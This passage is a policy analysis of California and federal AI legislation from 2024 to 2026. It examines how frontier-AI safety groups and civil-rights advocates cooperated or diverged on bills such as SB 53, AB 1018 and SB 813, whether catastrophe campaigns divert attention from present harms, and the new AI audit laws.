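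The joint letters also set different conditions for replacing state laws. The June 2026 signers wanted Congress to leave state laws alone until it offered far stronger protections "on each area it would erase." Stronger rules for frontier AI would not meet that condition if Congress also erased discrimination laws. The September signers opposed giving up strong state laws for "weaker federal standards," but did not require a replacement in each area. They separately asked Congress to let states add to federal rules, which is hard to reconcile with a deal that gives up civil-rights laws.

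None of these joint letters accuses a safety group of seeking a separate deal. The sharpest public criticism was of the draft itself, which Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said "trades away" laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). Three months later, her organization signed the September letter with the safety groups.

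ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI had meanwhile rejected a draft that offered them frontier rules but would have preempted other state laws. Their rejection is better evidence than Leicht's advice of what they would accept. The Alliance still wanted Congress to act, and in Fortune (2026) its senior policy manager argued that a federal framework would provide needed clarity for everyone.

Child-safety groups, which had helped defeat the 2025 ban, might also be offered a deal of their own. In June 2026, IAPP described talks between the White House and Blackburn over combining preemption with children's online safety legislation. Such a package could appeal to those groups while leaving civil-rights and catastrophic-risk advocates without the state laws they wanted.

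## Whether frontier bills take attention from present harms

Civil-rights and safety groups jointly defended the states' right to regulate AI but disagreed about what the states should regulate first. Some people who work on discrimination believe that campaigns about future catastrophe come at the expense of people whom AI already harms. EFF (2024) made this diversion claim in one sentence of its letter on SB 1047, but the claim is older than the bill. It combines several claims, some of which fit the record better than others.

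### The "pause" letter of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned that humans might lose control of their civilization, and asked for new regulators, independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI. It also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, but did not mention discrimination. The letter has collected more than 31,000 signatures.

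The letter's references included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that its priorities benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

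The four published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on March 31 through DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They attributed the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

Neither side was arguing about a state bill. In another letter published that October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode asked for three federal policies to address both present and future harms.

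### Four claims in one

The same month, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention from the harms that already exist.

At its strongest, the claim does not require anyone to stop caring about discrimination. It requires only that something be scarce. A committee can hear a limited number of bills, an advocacy group can write a limited number of letters, and a governor who wants good relations with the tech industry may sign only a few laws that it dislikes. A frontier law might also let politicians take credit for regulating AI while they leave employers, lenders and landlords alone. This reasoning produces four predictions:

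- People who hear about AI catastrophes will worry less about biased or faulty AI.
- Automated-decision bills will miss hearings or votes because legislators are busy with frontier bills.
- Money and staff will move from work on discrimination to work on catastrophe.
- A governor who has signed a frontier bill will be less willing to sign an automated-decision bill.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper, takes a similar approach to a broader version of the claim, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI and so distracts from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the fear. It also questions whether more hype would stop anyone from dealing with bias, but accepts that tech executives could distract from current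 harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

### How advocates put the claim in 2025 and 2026

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a UC Berkeley researcher who audits algorithms for discrimination, came closest to applying the claim to a state bill. In 2023 she argued that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start working on. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 in September 2025, Raji told CalMatters it was disappointing that the bill "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time."

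Raji may have been complaining about SB 53, which cleared its final vote that weekend, but she did not mention the bill. She blamed corporate influence, which she said she had also seen while helping with a report on how California should govern generative AI.

Others criticized Congress. Responding to the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, said the harms were "no longer theoretical." She was defending the states' power to act and did not criticize frontier bills.

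In June 2026, opponents of the Great American AI Act warned that it could discourage states from enforcing civil-rights laws, a more concrete danger than lost attention. Their letter to congressional leaders, which Check My Ads published, noted that the draft's supporters presented it mainly as a way to make state frontier-transparency laws federal. The signers expected AI companies to argue that almost any state law, including a civil-rights law, regulated the "development" of AI and was therefore invalid. They thought attorneys general with small budgets might then give up without contesting that argument in court.

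On this account, the preemption clause in a federal frontier law could damage state discrimination laws even if nobody lost interest in fighting discrimination. State frontier bills do not preempt other state laws, and several safety groups also opposed the federal draft.

No prominent critic from 2023 seems to have publicly withdrawn the diversion claim. EFF's silence on SB 53 is not evidence that it changed its mind, since that bill lacked several features EFF had disliked in SB 1047.

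### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

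Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants in each experiment to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only participants in the third experiment answered all three questions.

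The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so "significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
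| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

People who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but in general they did not become less worried about immediate harms. In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

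The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which the diversion claim predicts. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (corrected p = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. But participants in Study 3 rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits, while each participant in Study 2 rated only one of them, so Study 3 was not an exact repeat. The drop was probably due to chance, but the experiments do not completely rule out a small effect.

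Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention from present problems.

These results are limited evidence of what happens inside a legislature. A participant could rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a legislator has a limited number of bills and favors, and using them on one subject leaves fewer for another. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas legislators hear from lobbyists for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

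Safety campaigners may have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for emphasizing nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

Those examples do not include biased hiring or lending. A safety group that followed this advice would probably campaign alongside parents and unions, as happened with SB 53 and RAISE, but might never mention discrimination. Attention could therefore shift from civil-rights advocates' concerns to other present harms as well as to future ones.

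### Legislators' time

Trends in state legislation give the diversion claim some support, since legislators were moving away from broad automated-decision bills like AB 1018 while taking more interest in frontier bills. In its review of the 2026 sessions, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that legislators were introducing more AI bills than ever but had shifted from broad bills to ones on particular kinds of systems, such as chatbots, health tools and pricing algorithms. It also found that they had increased their scrutiny of frontier models.

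But frontier models were only one of several subjects that gained attention. The ACLU (2026) used software to sort state AI bills by theme and found that many of the popular themes concerned generative AI and creating task forces. If broad discrimination bills were crowded out, bills on chatbots and study commissions are as plausible a cause as bills on catastrophic risk.

The history of AB 1018 is a more direct test of whether frontier bills take attention from present harms. LAist reported that California's fiscal committees decided hundreds of bills in one sitting in August 2025, including more than 30 on technology and AI. Legislators delayed a proposal for a register of AI auditors until 2026. AB 1018 survived, and the FastDemocracy bill history shows it was ready for a Senate vote in both 2025 and 2026, so it did not fail for lack of committee time.

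A shortage of floor time is not a convincing explanation for AB 1018's failure either. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on August 31, 2026, the last day of the session, according to WilmerHale. AB 1018 was not among them, and the California Hospital Association, which opposed it, now lists it as dead in its *Bill Tracker*. The Senate could probably have made time for the bill if it had enough votes to pass.

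Individual legislators can also do only so much, but two worked on both kinds of problem in 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 947, the workplace bill, and SB 813, which creates a process for approving independent organizations to assess the risks of large AI models. Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1018 and AB 1405, which sets up the register of AI auditors. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from Senator McNerney's office, describes SB 813 and AB 1405 as the basis for a voluntary review system.

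Writing a bill about large-scale AI threats, SB 813, did not stop McNerney from passing one about automated firing, SB 947, in the same session. He promoted SB 813 by warning of "real threats to humanity" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Senate passed the two bills by similar margins, 29–9 and 31–7. Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then heard both within nine days, as its *SB 947* (2026) and its analysis of SB 813 show, and Newsom signed both.

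### What the outcomes can show

The results of three years in California look like this:

| Year | Frontier AI | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047 passed; Newsom vetoed it | AB 2930 died without a Senate floor vote |
| 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53 | Newsom vetoed SB 7; Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 |
| 2026 | Newsom signed SB 813, on voluntary risk assessments | Newsom signed SB 947; AB 1018 died |

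Only 2025 clearly looks like a trade-off. Both causes failed in 2024, and both had some success in 2026. But the only frontier bill counted for 2026 is SB 813, which sets up a voluntary program and so is not really a frontier bill like SB 1047 or SB 53. Without it, 2026 has a successful workplace bill and no frontier bill, which is what a trade-off would produce. Because the pattern depends on how one bill is classified, it is not strong evidence for either side.

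Opposition from business is a more likely reason for AB 1018's failure. SB 53 had nine registered opponents at the end, while AB 1018 had more than 70. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of AB 1018's sponsors, told CalMatters that she saw more lobbyists trying to kill the bill in the last week of the 2025 session than she had seen for any other AI bill. TechNet, an industry group whose members include Apple, Google and Nvidia, ran video ads against it. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) also reported that the industry's concerns helped stop the bill.

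Most of this opposition had nothing to do with SB 53, which put its main duties on about five AI companies. AB 1018 covered hospitals, banks, employers, landlords and courts, which would have had the same reasons to fight it if Scott Wiener had never written a frontier bill. Narrowing AB 1018 did not satisfy all of its opponents. The Orange County Business Council called the August 2026 amendments meaningful improvements but remained opposed (*Automated decision systems legislation reactivated*, 2026).

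The number of opponents explains the 2024 outcomes less well. SB 1047 had more than 170 opponents and still passed both houses, while AB 2930 had 26 and never got a Senate floor vote. The counts are not directly comparable, because many of SB 1047's opponents were start-ups that had signed one letter. Still, the contrast leaves open the possibility that legislators who had just taken a difficult vote on SB 1047 did not want to take another on AB 2930.

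Other states show that an automated-decision bill can fail without competition from a frontier bill. Colorado weakened its discrimination law without having a frontier bill, Connecticut's broad bills failed before Senator James Maroney added a frontier section, and New York's discrimination bill failed again after RAISE had become law. Competition could still have hurt automated-decision bills in California, but showing that would take evidence such as a legislative leader telling bill authors that there was room for only one AI bill. The committee analyses and the reporting on AB 1018 contain no such evidence.

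### The governor's willingness to sign

The strongest evidence for the diversion claim is Newsom's record in the fall of 2025. He signed SB 53 on September 29 and two weeks later vetoed SB 7, which dealt with automated decisions at work. AB 1018 was already on hold so that Bauer-Kahan could negotiate with Newsom's office, although Gordon thought it could have passed. Newsom had presidential ambitions and might well have preferred to anger the tech industry only once that fall.

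Newsom gave different reasons for vetoing SB 7. According to HR Dive, he wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about unregulated automated decisions, but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses that used harmless tools, restricted some uses too broadly, and did not directly address misuse. Veto messages do not always give a governor's real motives, and these objections resemble the business case against the bill.

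McNerney returned with SB 947, a narrower bill that concentrated on discipline and dismissal. The California Chamber of Commerce still led the opposition and complained that the definitions were too broad, but Newsom signed it. This makes his earlier explanation more credible, because it suggests he was willing to approve a narrower bill despite business opposition.

The signings of September 30, 2026, also suggest that Newsom had no fixed limit on the AI laws he would sign. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the governor's press release from that day, covers four workplace bills backed by the state's labor federation. It also announces a requirement that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps to reduce bias. Another new law makes gene-synthesis companies verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out. Safety advocates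 worry that someone could use synthetic genes to make a biological weapon, and Newsom approved this measure together with rules on bias and automated firing.

Still, 2026 was an unusual year. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) reported that Newsom, in his last months as governor, was considering 1,160 bills and drawing attention to his work on AI. He may have been readier to sign AI laws than in 2025. The broadest discrimination bill, AB 1018, never reached him, so nobody knows whether he would have signed it.

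### Money and staff

Money is harder to trace because California's lobbying reports list an organization's total spending and the bills it worked on, but do not break the total down by bill. Most of the available figures are for grants and whole budgets.

| Organization | Main concern | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Catastrophic risk | Spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants |
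| Future of Life Institute | Catastrophic risk | Received about $4.2 million from the Musk Foundation in 2021 |
| Greenlining Institute | Economic and racial justice | Spent $11.3 million in 2024, on all its work |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Algorithmic bias | Received $1.33 million over three years from the Ford Foundation in August 2023 |
| DAIR | Present harms of AI | Received $1.1 million over two years from the Ford Foundation in August 2023 |

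The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The Ford Foundation's grants came five months after the pause letter, and both were larger than its earlier ones. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant to about $443,000, and its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without giving a timetable. The pause letter clearly did not cause these funders to abandon the field, and it may have made AI of any kind a more attractive cause. But the grants went to national research and advocacy groups, so they are weak evidence of how many lobbyists TechEquity could afford in Sacramento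 in 2025.

Without frontier bills, most safety money probably still would not have gone to civil-rights groups. Donors such as Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the Future of Life Institute's board, support AI safety because they fear catastrophe, and would more likely have paid for technical research or biosecurity than for a campaign about mortgage software. The Heising-Simons Foundation could more plausibly shift money between the two causes because it funds both Encode and Greenlining, but there is no evidence that it has done so.

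Advocacy groups can reassign staff more easily than they can change a donor's priorities. Alajaji wrote that EFF monitored nearly 100 California bills in the 2025–26 session, on subjects from 3D printers to police surveillance. Any time spent on a frontier bill came from other work, but with so many subjects, probably little of it came from work on discrimination. Groups that supported both kinds of bills also seem to have given up little time, since TechEquity's brief endorsement of SB 53 took far less work than sponsoring AB 1018.

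Encode is the only organization whose effort visibly shifted, from an early interest in algorithmic bias to frontier AI laws. This is the strongest evidence in the record that frontier bills take attention from present harms, because Encode could have lobbied for both causes but concentrated on one. However, it is only one group, and civil-rights advocates had 57 organizations supporting AB 1018 without it.

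### The reverse claim

Safety advocates could make the opposite complaint, that broad anti-discrimination laws discredit all state AI regulation and so endanger frontier laws. No major safety group seems to have said this publicly. Anton Leicht's proposal to trade other state AI laws for federal frontier rules comes closest, since it assumes that industry most wants to remove those other laws.

The argument has some basis. Discrimination laws apply to many more organizations than frontier laws do, so they draw more opponents and higher cost estimates. Those opponents argue against state regulation in general. The Orange County Business Council, for example, warned that AB 1018 would add to a "patchwork" of state requirements and might conflict with federal ones. Supporters of federal preemption make the same objection, and a broad federal law could displace SB 53 as well.

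The lawsuit over Colorado's discrimination law also gave safety groups reason to worry, because a ruling that limited the state's power to regulate AI developers could, depending on its reasoning, help companies challenge other states' laws. xAI filed the case, and the Justice Department joined it two weeks later, on April 24, 2026, according to In-House Counsel Tracker's *AI State Legislation*.

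Colorado's troubles with its AI law have not visibly hurt frontier bills so far. New York's RAISE Act became law after Colorado first postponed that law, and Illinois enacted SB 315 less than two months after Colorado replaced it.

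## How much the two groups cooperated, and whether it helped both

Even if frontier bills did not hold back automated-decision bills, the two groups of advocates may have done little to help each other. California's registers provide a rough measure. In 2025, seven organizations supported both SB 53, that year's frontier bill, and AB 1018, the main automated-decision bill. These organizations work on labor, privacy, economic justice, children's media or the power of tech companies. No catastrophic-risk group supported AB 1018, and none of the established civil-rights organizations that supported AB 1018 also supported SB 53.

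### The dual supporters

The table traces the seven organizations back to the 2024 bills. It combines a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with a list from July. The other lists come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analyses of AB 2930 and AB 1018, and from the same Assembly committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Organization | SB 1047, June and July 2024 | AB 2930, July 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | AB 1018, July 2025 |
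|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Support | Sponsor | Support |
| TechEquity | Support from July | Support | Support | Sponsor |
| SEIU California | Support | Not listed | Support | Sponsor |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Not listed | Support | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Not listed | Not listed | Support | Support |
| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Not listed | Support | Support |
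| Tech Oversight | Not listed | Not listed | Support | Support |

The count of seven treats Tech Oversight California, on the SB 53 list, and the Tech Oversight Project, on the AB 1018 list, as one organization. Only Economic Security and TechEquity supported all four bills. The lists record which organizations filed letters, so an organization's absence from a list does not show that it objected to the bill or did nothing.

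SB 53 had 54 supporters and AB 1018 had 57, and seven organizations were on both lists. In 2024, only two organizations supported both SB 1047 and AB 2930: Economic Security and, from July, TechEquity. But AB 1018's list was more than four times as long as AB 2930's, which alone would produce more matches.

The registers do not show all the overlap in support. Public Citizen asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047 and later registered its support for AB 1018. The National Organization for Women also wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, and its California affiliate supported AB 1018 a year later. Neither organization was on a register for a frontier bill.

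Groups concerned with present harms supported a frontier bill, but the safety groups did not support either automated-decision bill. Few other groups supported both kinds of bill. Of the many child-safety groups that supported SB 53, only Common Sense Media was listed as supporting AB 1018, and 50 of AB 1018's 57 supporters took no recorded position on SB 53. Nearly all the support across the two camps came from a handful of organizations positioned between them.

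The University of California supported SB 53, which could let it run the CalCompute cluster, and opposed AB 1018, which its health system expected to cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Encode's record

Encode was the safety group most likely to support an automated-decision bill, because algorithmic bias was one of its main concerns when it started. By June 2024 its public case for regulation had changed. The part of its SB 1047 letter that committee staff quoted mentioned the "national security and public safety implications" of frontier models but not discrimination. A year later Encode sponsored SB 53 and took no recorded position on AB 1018.

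Encode came closest to helping the other side in 2026, with SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on independent assessments of AI. The bill proposed a seven-member state commission to write the standards, with one seat for civil society and one for workers, both filled by the governor. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Encode would support the bill only if the Legislature made some of the appointments. McNerney agreed to let the Assembly speaker choose the civil-society member and the Senate Rules Committee choose the workers' representative.

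That change could have helped unions and civil-rights groups, which had more allies in the Legislature than in Newsom's office, but Encode argued for it as a check on the executive branch. The change also may not have lasted. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes a final law that gives the work to the Government Operations Agency.

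### Why most groups stayed apart

The evidence on why the two groups did not cooperate more is mostly indirect. Advocates write letters to explain why they support or oppose a bill, but they have little reason to explain why they ignored one.

The simplest explanation is that the groups have different missions. A person whose job is to prevent mass casualties can reasonably leave tenant screening to someone else. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) shows how narrowly some safety advocates define the field. Moses, who was looking for a way into state politics, listed two groups, Encode and Fathom (the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813), as having a "real focus on X risks, and not child safety or any other issue." Moses's priorities for new laws are emergency shutdown powers, outside evaluation and binding safety standards, and do not include discrimination. This is one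 newcomer's view, but it matches what the safety groups did in Sacramento.

The safety groups also had few people. Moses repeats Nikola Jurkovic's estimate that only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety in California legislation, a figure that comes without a list of who was counted. If it is roughly right, the groups could not have run a second campaign as demanding as the one for SB 53.

But small staffs do not explain why the safety groups did not even send a letter supporting AB 1018, since most of the bill's early supporters had only added their names to a joint letter. TechEquity sponsored AB 1018 and still sent someone to speak briefly for SB 53 in a week when both bills had hearings. A safety group could have done the same for AB 1018 with little effort.

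Perhaps nobody asked either group to support the other's bill. Sponsors build a list of supporters by contacting groups they already know. Encode helped bring child-safety organizations to SB 53, while TechEquity and SEIU California gathered unions, legal-aid offices and fair-housing groups for AB 1018. There is no record of either side inviting the other's core members. To invite them, someone would have had to see the two bills as related, and little in either bill suggested a connection.

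Distrust probably mattered less in the states than the arguments of 2023 suggest. Safety and civil-rights groups signed joint letters against federal preemption in June 2025, a few weeks before the hearings on SB 53 and AB 1018, so they were able to cooperate when both had something to lose.

Tactics are harder to rule out as a reason SB 53's sponsors did not publicly support AB 1018. They were narrowing their bill to win over a governor who had vetoed the last one, and publicly supporting AB 1018 could have annoyed the same officials. No sponsor has given this as a reason. Anton Leicht later addressed a similar problem in Congress, advising safety groups to leave present harms out of their federal proposals so that industry would find them easier to accept. He wrote after SB 53 had passed, so his advice cannot explain what happened in California that summer.

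Donors could also have discouraged groups from working on each other's bills, but there is no evidence that any grant included a condition against it.

The explanations that best fit the record are that the two groups had separate missions and separate networks. These explain why groups on both sides stayed silent, including civil-rights groups that had no particular objection to frontier bills.

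### Agreeing on a bill without agreeing on the reasons

The AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argue that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones can cooperate without settling which harms matter more. They call this an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, an economic-justice group can support a public computing cluster because it dislikes monopolies, while a safety group supports it because researchers could use it to test dangerous models.

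The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 made different arguments for the same bills. Economic Security argued mainly about competition, and its fellow sponsors argued mainly about catastrophe. This approach suits legislatures because a vote counts the same whatever the reason for it, but it works only when both sides want the measure.

Safety groups needed the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 far more than civil-rights groups did, which makes the provision a weaker example of a shared benefit. California already protects employees who report violations of the law, and much of the discrimination that worries civil-rights advocates is illegal. A worker who discovered that a hiring tool unlawfully rejected women would already have some protection, but an engineer who discovered that a model could help someone build a weapon might have no violation to report, because no law set a safety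 standard for the model. SB 53 filled that gap for certain employees.

Outside audits are a better candidate. In a 2024 report on AI accountability, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended a single system of audits with different criteria for different risks, such as dangerous capabilities in a general-purpose model and discrimination in hiring. Both kinds of audit need competent, independent auditors with access to a company's records. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the report in its analysis of AB 1018.

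In 2024 the two groups had surprisingly few opponents in common, which weakened another argument for an alliance. Of the 21 organizations opposed to SB 1047 in June, only the Consumer Technology Association and California Life Sciences were also among the 26 opposed to AB 2930 two weeks later. Google lobbied against both bills, though it was not on the June list of SB 1047 opponents. Otherwise, tech and general business associations opposed SB 1047, the frontier AI bill, while banks, insurers and hospitals opposed AB 2930, the automated-decision bill.

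The opponents overlapped more in 2025, when the California Chamber of Commerce led the campaign against AB 1018 and demanded changes to SB 53. It objected to audits in both bills on much the same grounds. Its coalition wrote that AB 1018 would create a "costly cottage industry" of auditors with no standards of care, and it also warned of a cottage industry under SB 53. Both groups of advocates needed to answer this argument and could have prepared a response together.

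### The audit laws of 2026

By July 2026, legislators had removed audit requirements from SB 53, from SB 503 on bias in health care software, and from two bills on companion chatbots. They removed those in AB 1018 in August. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee noted in July that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who could conduct audits and by what standards.

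Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 and McNerney's SB 813 were meant to remove that obstacle. In June 2026, the two legislators announced that they would amend the bills so that they work together. Bauer-Kahan said the result would protect communities from "AI harms and unchecked power in the hands of a few companies," according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The phrase could cover a biased lending model or an AI that escapes control, so supporters of either cause could agree with it.

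From 2029, AB 1405 allows only people and firms registered with the state to sell the AI audits it covers. Auditors must be independent of the companies they check, may not audit their own work, and must keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years. The state can remove auditors who break the rules.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, the registry was originally due in 2027. Auditors would also have had to wait a year before taking a job with a company they had audited. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

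SB 813 covers a more select group of auditors, called independent verification organizations. The July version proposed two sets of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would help auditors check whether a system complied with state law, which could include laws against discrimination. An "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that went well beyond the legal minimum on safety, reliability and security. Civil-rights advocates had more to gain from the minimum standard, and safety advocates from the advanced one.

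The two bills proposed the kind of shared institution that an alliance could have built. The table shows which advocates registered for the bills and what the same groups had done in 2025.

| Organization | SB 53 | AB 1018 | AB 1405, April 2025 | SB 813, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland Privacy | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Transparency Coalition.ai | Support | Not listed | Support | Support |
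| California Initiative on Technology and Democracy | Not listed | Support | Support | Not listed |
| Mothers Against Media Addiction | Support | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| Encode | Support | Not listed | Not listed | Support if amended |
| Secure AI Project | Support | Not listed | Not listed | Support if amended |

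The AB 1405 list is from the bill's first hearing, on April 1, 2025 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025), more than a year before the bills' authors linked them. The Alliance for Secure AI and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, later urged the committee to advance both bills. In the network's letter to Bauer-Kahan, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence*, Deb (2026) wrote that the state should set goals for "safety, privacy, security, and accuracy," a list that does not include fairness.

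Of the seven dual supporters from 2025, only Oakland Privacy registered support for SB 813. The absence of TechEquity and SEIU California is striking because they sponsored AB 1018, which had required outside audits and was still awaiting a Senate vote. They may have been too busy trying to save that bill, and they may also have seen little value in SB 813's voluntary system while they were asking for a mandatory one.

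SB 813 also contained a clause that gave civil-rights groups a reason for caution. If someone sued over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor had examined the system under the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A company accused of discrimination could therefore cite its audit in court. By contrast, complying with AB 2930, which a civil-rights coalition had supported, would have had no bearing on lawsuits under other laws, according to staff. No civil-rights group is on record as objecting to the SB 813 clause.

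Business groups responded more consistently than the advocates did. The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405 in a letter that called the auditing profession "virtually non-existent." The Chamber then said it would oppose SB 813, which would create standards for that profession, unless McNerney changed it. It argued, reasonably, that seven commissioners could not master every industry that uses AI, and that established standards bodies would do the job better. But audits could not go ahead without standards, and the Chamber also objected to SB 813's way of writing them.

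Staff had already answered part of the Chamber's case in 2025, when they pointed out that several firms were auditing AI, largely because New York City had required bias audits of hiring tools. Critics have found that civil-rights ordinance easy to avoid, but it helped create an auditing industry that supporters of frontier bills could cite when they proposed their own audit requirements.

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 in September 2026, but Moses notes that neither requires any developer to be audited. SB 1119, which passed the same month, does mandate audits. Tobey and colleagues describe it as the only US law requiring companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits. Civil-rights and safety advocates had both spent years asking for mandatory audits, but neither group won California's first such requirement.

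They may get another chance. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and recommend by mid-November whether to make independent verification mandatory. If it becomes mandatory, the choice of which risks it covers would be important. In a June 2026 essay that the privacy committee's staff quoted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. A California requirement limited to those areas would give safety groups much of what they want but leave out bias.

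### Whether joint support changed votes or provisions

The two automated-decision bills each received 50 votes in the Assembly, although AB 1018 had many more registered supporters than AB 2930. AB 2930 had 13, two of whom also backed that year's frontier bill. AB 1018 had 57, including all seven organizations that supported both kinds of bill.

The larger coalition may still have kept the total from falling, since AB 1018 was a stronger bill with many more opponents and an election had changed the Assembly's membership in between. But there is no sign that the coalition won over legislators who had opposed the earlier bill.

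The frontier bills give only slightly better evidence. SB 53, which had additional labor and child-safety allies, did better than SB 1047 in the Assembly but not in the Senate. It was also far less demanding, so the new allies alone do not explain the better Assembly vote.

Committee votes suggest that the two causes differed more in how much opposition they faced than in how many allies they had. In 2024, the Assembly privacy committee gave eight votes each to SB 1047, the frontier bill, and AB 2930, the automated-decision bill. No member voted against SB 1047, but three voted against AB 2930. Reducing opposition would have helped AB 2930 more than adding supporters, and a letter from a safety group would not have reassured a bank or a hospital.

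Joint support had a clearer effect on the bills' text, though only for one side. SB 53 kept the plan for the CalCompute cluster, which was the main interest of Economic Security, one of the bill's sponsors. The law gives labor organizations three seats on the group planning the cluster, and that group is to recommend how CalCompute could give priority to the state's existing public employees. SEIU California and the labor federation had good reason to like both provisions, although the committee's analysis does not record who proposed them.

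Nothing comparable happened on discrimination. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 gained a duty to test for bias, and there is no sign that a dual supporter asked for one as a condition of its endorsement. AB 1018 gained nothing from the safety groups because they were not involved. When legislators removed its testing requirement in August 2026, those groups did not owe the bill's sponsors any help.

SB 53 also benefited from appearing to have broad support. Committee staff told legislators in the opening summary of their analysis that the bill was backed by "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups, and Anthropic." That description would have been much less impressive without the unions and the other dual supporters. AB 1018 lacked a similar range of support because its backers came almost entirely from groups that legislators would have expected to support it.

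### What cooperation costs

A closer alliance would have had a downside, especially if advocates had tried to combine their bills. SB 53 had nine registered opponents in September 2025, and AB 1018 had 66 that July. AB 1018's opponents included associations of obstetricians, staffing agencies and aerospace companies, few of which had any stake in how OpenAI or Google tests a frontier model. A combined bill would have given all of them a reason to oppose SB 53's frontier-model provisions too.

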